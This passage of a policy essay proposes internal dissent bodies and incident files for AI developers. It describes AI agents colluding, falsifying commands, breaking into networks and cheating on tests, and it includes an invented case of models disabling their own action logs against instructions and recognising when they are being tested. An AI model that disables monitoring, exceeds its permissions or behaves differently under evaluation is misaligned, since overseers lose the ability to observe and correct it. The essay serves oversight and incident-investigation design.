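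Every extra reader is a security risk, as companies will point out, because the records of a hacking incident are partly instructions for hacking and may also reveal how the company trains its models. This risk justifies controlling where reviewers work, but not restricting what they read. Aman's reviewers search secret files inside Aman, and the outside investigators worked on OpenAI's premises.

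### Deciding what counts as an incident

Shuttle managers kept flying by declining to call a foam loss an anomaly, and NASA put off an independent inquiry into Starliner by not declaring a mishap. A dissent body therefore needs the power to open a file without the project's consent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Ortega that AI developers decide in advance which types of events are reportable. This would help because they would choose before knowing whose project the rule would embarrass.

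Under the US law published by GovInfo, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates railway accidents that involve a death or substantial property damage, with some exceptions, but chooses which road accidents to investigate. A dissent body could similarly open a file automatically for some events, such as an agent reaching a network without permission or altering a record of its own actions, and choose to open one on anything else that worried it. If the automatic list had included unauthorised communication between agents, OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have led to a file regardless of what the on-call staff thought of it.

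But such events may be common. In ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks look for ways to cheat. If the body treated every attempt as a separate anomaly, it would soon have a list that nobody read. It would need to group events by mechanism, so that a thousand agents using the same hole made one entry. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system similarly merges several reports of one incident. The body would also need a say in closing entries, because shuttle managers had closed some of their foam anomalies for poor reasons.

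### Objections that mean something, and answers to them

The body's objections are informative only if it is also free to agree with the official reading and say so. But it may agree too readily, because agreeing is less work and makes fewer enemies, and after a few years of doing so it would be a rubber stamp. To guard against this, it could tell staff how often it has agreed and put a probability on each reading, so that others can later check its record. It should also look for employees who already hold the minority view and let them write it up themselves, since real dissenters worked better than role-players in Charlan Nemeth's experiments.

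When the body objects, someone has to reply. Shlomo Kashi could not challenge naval intelligence's answer to his letter about Hezbollah's missiles because he never received it. An AI company should assign the reply to someone who can stop the run or release in question, and give her a deadline. Her reply should state which interpretation she accepts, why, and what would change her mind. European law does not go this far. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), providers of AI systems must investigate incidents, but no specific rule requires them to report their findings.

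People who are required to respond can still respond badly, so a dissent body could grade the answers it receives and send the poor ones to the company's directors. The NTSB grades answers to its recommendations. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it sent recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*, reports that the board rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses. The two agencies disagree, for instance, about requiring a system that the NTSB's chair said could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB cannot force the FAA to require the system, but anyone can see which answers the board found inadequate.

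### An open file of unresolved readings

Kashi checked his unsolved questions every month, but this practice depended on him. A more durable file would record the rival readings of each incident, how likely the reviewers and the decision-maker think each reading is, and which observations would require them to review the incident again. "An agent stops a logging program outside a test, against its instructions" is precise enough for an engineer who has never opened the file to recognise, and perhaps for an automatic search to find, whereas "new evidence" is too vague.

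Such a file would keep growing, and managers would soon complain about arguments that never end. There is also no obvious time to close an entry about AI, because a tendency can pass from one model to the next. Keeping each entry open until somebody names the observation that settled it would be safer than letting entries lapse after a year unless renewed, since the company could lose a warning because someone was too busy to renew it. The file would be longer, but software could check for many of the observations.

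The number of entries doesn't reliably show a trend, because a company that looks harder for problems will record more of them. NASA says its voluntary aviation reports cannot show total frequency or a stable trend, and *The Agent Incident Registry* repeats that warning.

### Money, careers and a way out of the company

Shuttle managers bought their safety work from NASA's centres, and the heads of Aman's Review Department were colonels who criticised generals. An AI company could avoid the funding problem by having its directors set the dissent body's budget. Reviewers' careers are harder to separate from the company's interests. A reviewer who holds company shares may lose money when a release is delayed, even if she has never reported to a product manager, so the company should pay its reviewers in cash.

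*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for a similar body. Internal auditors check whether a company's risk management works and report to its board, so directors need not rely on managers to report their own failings. Schuett argues that AI developers need this because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, and because developers do not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. He acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

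A reviewer who has spent years away from the product may lose that ability. Bringing in researchers for two years and then returning them to their old work would keep the body well informed, as long as nobody they had criticised could decide what job they returned to.

A dissent body inside a company eventually runs out of people to appeal to. Staff who reach that point may talk to the press. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while." Time's readers can't check that claim. The senator's office asked OpenAI for a list of such incidents, and asked whether it had restricted what the outside investigators could see. A dissent body with the right to report outside the company could have sent an investigator the records along with the claim.

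The company's lawyers will dislike this, because a memo arguing that an incident was part of a pattern would be useful evidence against the company in court. Managers who expect that will discourage people from writing such memos. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up Chatzipanagiotis's argument that AI should follow aviation in separating incident reports from liability and in having independent investigators. *Beyond Training* warns that companies tend to suppress reports, or regulators to politicise them, unless investigators are separate from both. So the outside recipient should be an investigator with no power to fine the company, though victims could still sue over the harm itself.

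### A short power to delay

Engineers delayed the shuttle mission STS-119 without having to prove that its valves were dangerous. A dissent body could have a limited version of that power. Its head could stop a training run or release for up to ten working days to carry out a specified check, once for each new observation. The hold would then end unless the decision-maker extended it, and the chief executive could lift it early by giving reasons in writing.

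Ten days is arbitrary, but the power needs a limit. A body that keeps forbidding safe things loses support, as the MIT researchers warned NASA. A short hold also gives managers less reason to press reviewers to keep quiet. Ten days would be too short to retrain a model, but long enough for many reruns.

Some members of Congress have proposed a much larger power. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That might be useful once officials agree there is an emergency, but a short hold is for the earlier stage, when informed people still disagree about whether anything is wrong.

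### Inside the company, across the industry or in government

A body inside the developer can see the logs on the day of the incident and knows how the system works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares staffing such a function with insiders, who make it easier to protect secrets, and with outsiders, who are more independent. Either way, the body would depend on the company's leaders, as the Review Department depends on the trust of Aman's chief.

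An industry body could notice that three companies had each dismissed the same behaviour as a peculiarity of their own tests. Developers already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Its director told Congress in June that understanding how advanced models affect the security of critical infrastructure was increasingly important (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But members of an industry body would have to show their worst incidents to competitors, and any of them could leave. Israel tried to create a joint review body for its intelligence agencies but failed, even though the agencies shared a government.

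Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal investigative body modelled on the NTSB. In passages quoted by Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that as far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. The body they propose could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only when clear triggers were met, limit each investigation to the incident and keep some information confidential.

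The NTSB is an imperfect model. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questions the independence of its aviation investigations because the agency relies on outside help, and AI investigators would probably rely even more on the company they were investigating. The NTSB also has to determine a probable cause, which works well when the wreckage makes the cause clear. When the evidence supports two explanations, an AI board should publish the one it rejected along with the one it chose.

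Other published proposals mostly concern audits and reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. Under the bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, licensed organisations would audit developers to find critical safety incidents, and each violation would carry a $1 million penalty. Industry critics consider the auditing too aggressive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, puts independent verification and whistleblower protections under one heading, which makes sense because outside reviewers often learn where to look from someone inside. One proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' collection *Emerging Technology* asks Congress to set up an incident reporting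 system, on the grounds that existing databases suit public accountability better than government use. StateScoop reports a suggestion that companies in Utah's regulatory trial scheme pledge to publish what their investigations find.

The White House has also begun to ask developers for incident reports. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after the practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

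Audits and reports would help a dissenter by preserving facts, but they don't necessarily preserve an argument about what those facts meant. An auditor mainly checks whether a company follows sound practice, and officials learn from a reporting system that something happened. A review board might preserve such an argument. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that members of both parties had proposed one. Its prospects are uncertain. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

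The best arrangement is probably a body inside each large developer, with a right to send unresolved readings to a government investigator. Only people inside OpenAI could have acted between the alert of 27 June and the break-in two weeks later, but it would have taken an investigator with legal powers to insist on the questions that OpenAI's agreement left out, such as whether the incident was part of a pattern. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) suggests a way to join the two by requiring independent reviewers embedded in the companies. Baird wants that done right away, while a bipartisan commission like the one after the September 2001 attacks works out the government's wider role.

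### A constructed example: the agents that stopped the log

In an invented example, a developer tests whether its model can repair a broken database. In 6 of 200 runs, the model stops the program that logs its actions and then finishes the repair. The test's designers find that they had left the disk almost full, so the logging was blocking the repair. They conclude that the test was at fault, and this becomes the official explanation. But two engineers think the model generally tends to remove monitoring that gets in its way.

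**Week 1.** Stopping a log is on the automatic list, so the dissent body opens a file. The designers and the two engineers write one document together, which includes these predictions:

| Check | If the test was at fault | If the tendency is general |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, with the disk repaired | Almost no agent stops the log | Almost no agent stops the log |
| New task, in which logging slows the agent down and the instructions forbid stopping it | About 1 run in 1,000 | About 1 run in 100 |

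The document goes to the head of research, who has five working days to answer. She accepts the official reading, puts the chance of a general tendency at 20 per cent, and orders both checks.

In week 2, no agent stops the log in 200 runs with the disk repaired. The designers want to close the investigation. The reviewers object that both readings predicted this result, since a model that removes obstacles would not act once the obstacle is gone.

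**Week 4.** In 400 runs of the new task, two agents stop the log. The chance of exactly two cases is about 15 per cent if the tendency is general and 5 per cent if it isn't, so the head of research should raise her estimate that it is general from 20 to 41 per cent. She keeps the official reading, but has engineers put logging out of the agents' reach in the company's product. She postpones doing the same on staff machines because it would be a nuisance. The file stays open, and she must reconsider if any agent stops a log against instructions outside a test.

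In week 8, a new version of the model, due for release in week 12, takes the second test, and none of the 400 agents stops the log. If the new version would have inherited any tendency the old one had, this result cuts the estimate from 41 per cent to about 2 per cent. But in 390 of the runs the model wrote that it might be in a test, so the reviewers also record the estimate based on only the other ten runs, which is 38 per cent.

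In week 11, the new version stops a logging program on a staff machine that has locked a file the model is trying to move, although its instructions forbid stopping the program. Staff have given it about 150 comparable tasks. Someone whose estimate was 38 per cent should now raise it to 62, while someone who started at 2 should go up only to about 5. They agree about what happened but disagree about how far to trust tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

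After the event, the head of research must reconsider, and the dissent body holds the release for ten working days. Engineers restart the model from points in the staff member's transcript, which looks less like a test. The model stops the log in 31 of 50 restarts, and in 29 of 50 when the engineers add a note that the safety team relies on the log.

**Week 13.** The head of research withdraws the official reading, and the company releases the model after protecting the logs on staff machines too.

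If nothing had happened in week 11, the release would have gone ahead on time with the question still open, and the dissent body would have done its job just as well. The example is optimistic in assuming that the head of research takes her own numbers seriously. A real head of research could write down 20 per cent in the first week and never think about it again.

### Where the comparison with spies and spacecraft fails

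AI developers have far more incidents to interpret than aviation investigators do. American aviation has about three accidents or incidents a day, most of them involving small private aircraft, and the law requires the NTSB to investigate every one. According to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, it had 416 employees for all its work in September 2025, down from 445 in the previous financial year. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single test. A dissent body would have to sample incidents and use models for most of the sorting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes research in which language models infer possible causes from incident reports, and a similar tool could suggest rival readings with little effort. But people would still examine only a few of those readings closely.

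AI also changes faster than investigators can work. The NTSB and the aviation regulator were still arguing 20 months after the Washington collision. But airliners fly for decades, so a late finding can protect passengers. Anthropic released a successor to Claude Mythos 5 before the British institute published its full analysis of the older model's behaviour. A late finding about a model matters mainly if later models share the fault, so each entry in the open file should include a test that the company can run on the next version.

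Competition can also discourage developers from looking for faults or delaying a release. NASA could postpone a shuttle flight without losing passengers to another agency, but a developer that holds a release for ten days may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same fault and whose staff have not looked for it. The more careful company may also look worse because it has more incidents to disclose. An internal body can't do much about this, but reporting triggers set by law would at least require every large developer to look for faults.

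Finally, AI agents may try to mislead investigators, which makes intelligence a closer comparison than the foam on the shuttle's tank. Egypt disguised its preparations for war in 1973 as an exercise. But Aman did not have Egyptian officers summarise the evidence for it, whereas Wijk and colleagues relied on one of the attackers' own models. They worried that reading about collusion might make the model more likely to collude. When it searched for falsified commands, it found 96 transcripts but missed the agent that had started the main message board, even though that agent had also falsified commands.

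Investigators could estimate how much such a search misses by planting falsified transcripts among the real ones. If the search found 40 of 50 planted cases, then finding 96 real ones would suggest that there are about 120 in all. They could also repeat the search with another company's model. But planted cases can only imitate tricks that the investigators have thought of. If a model hid its actions in some other way, the reviewers might see nothing wrong and sincerely agree with the official reading.
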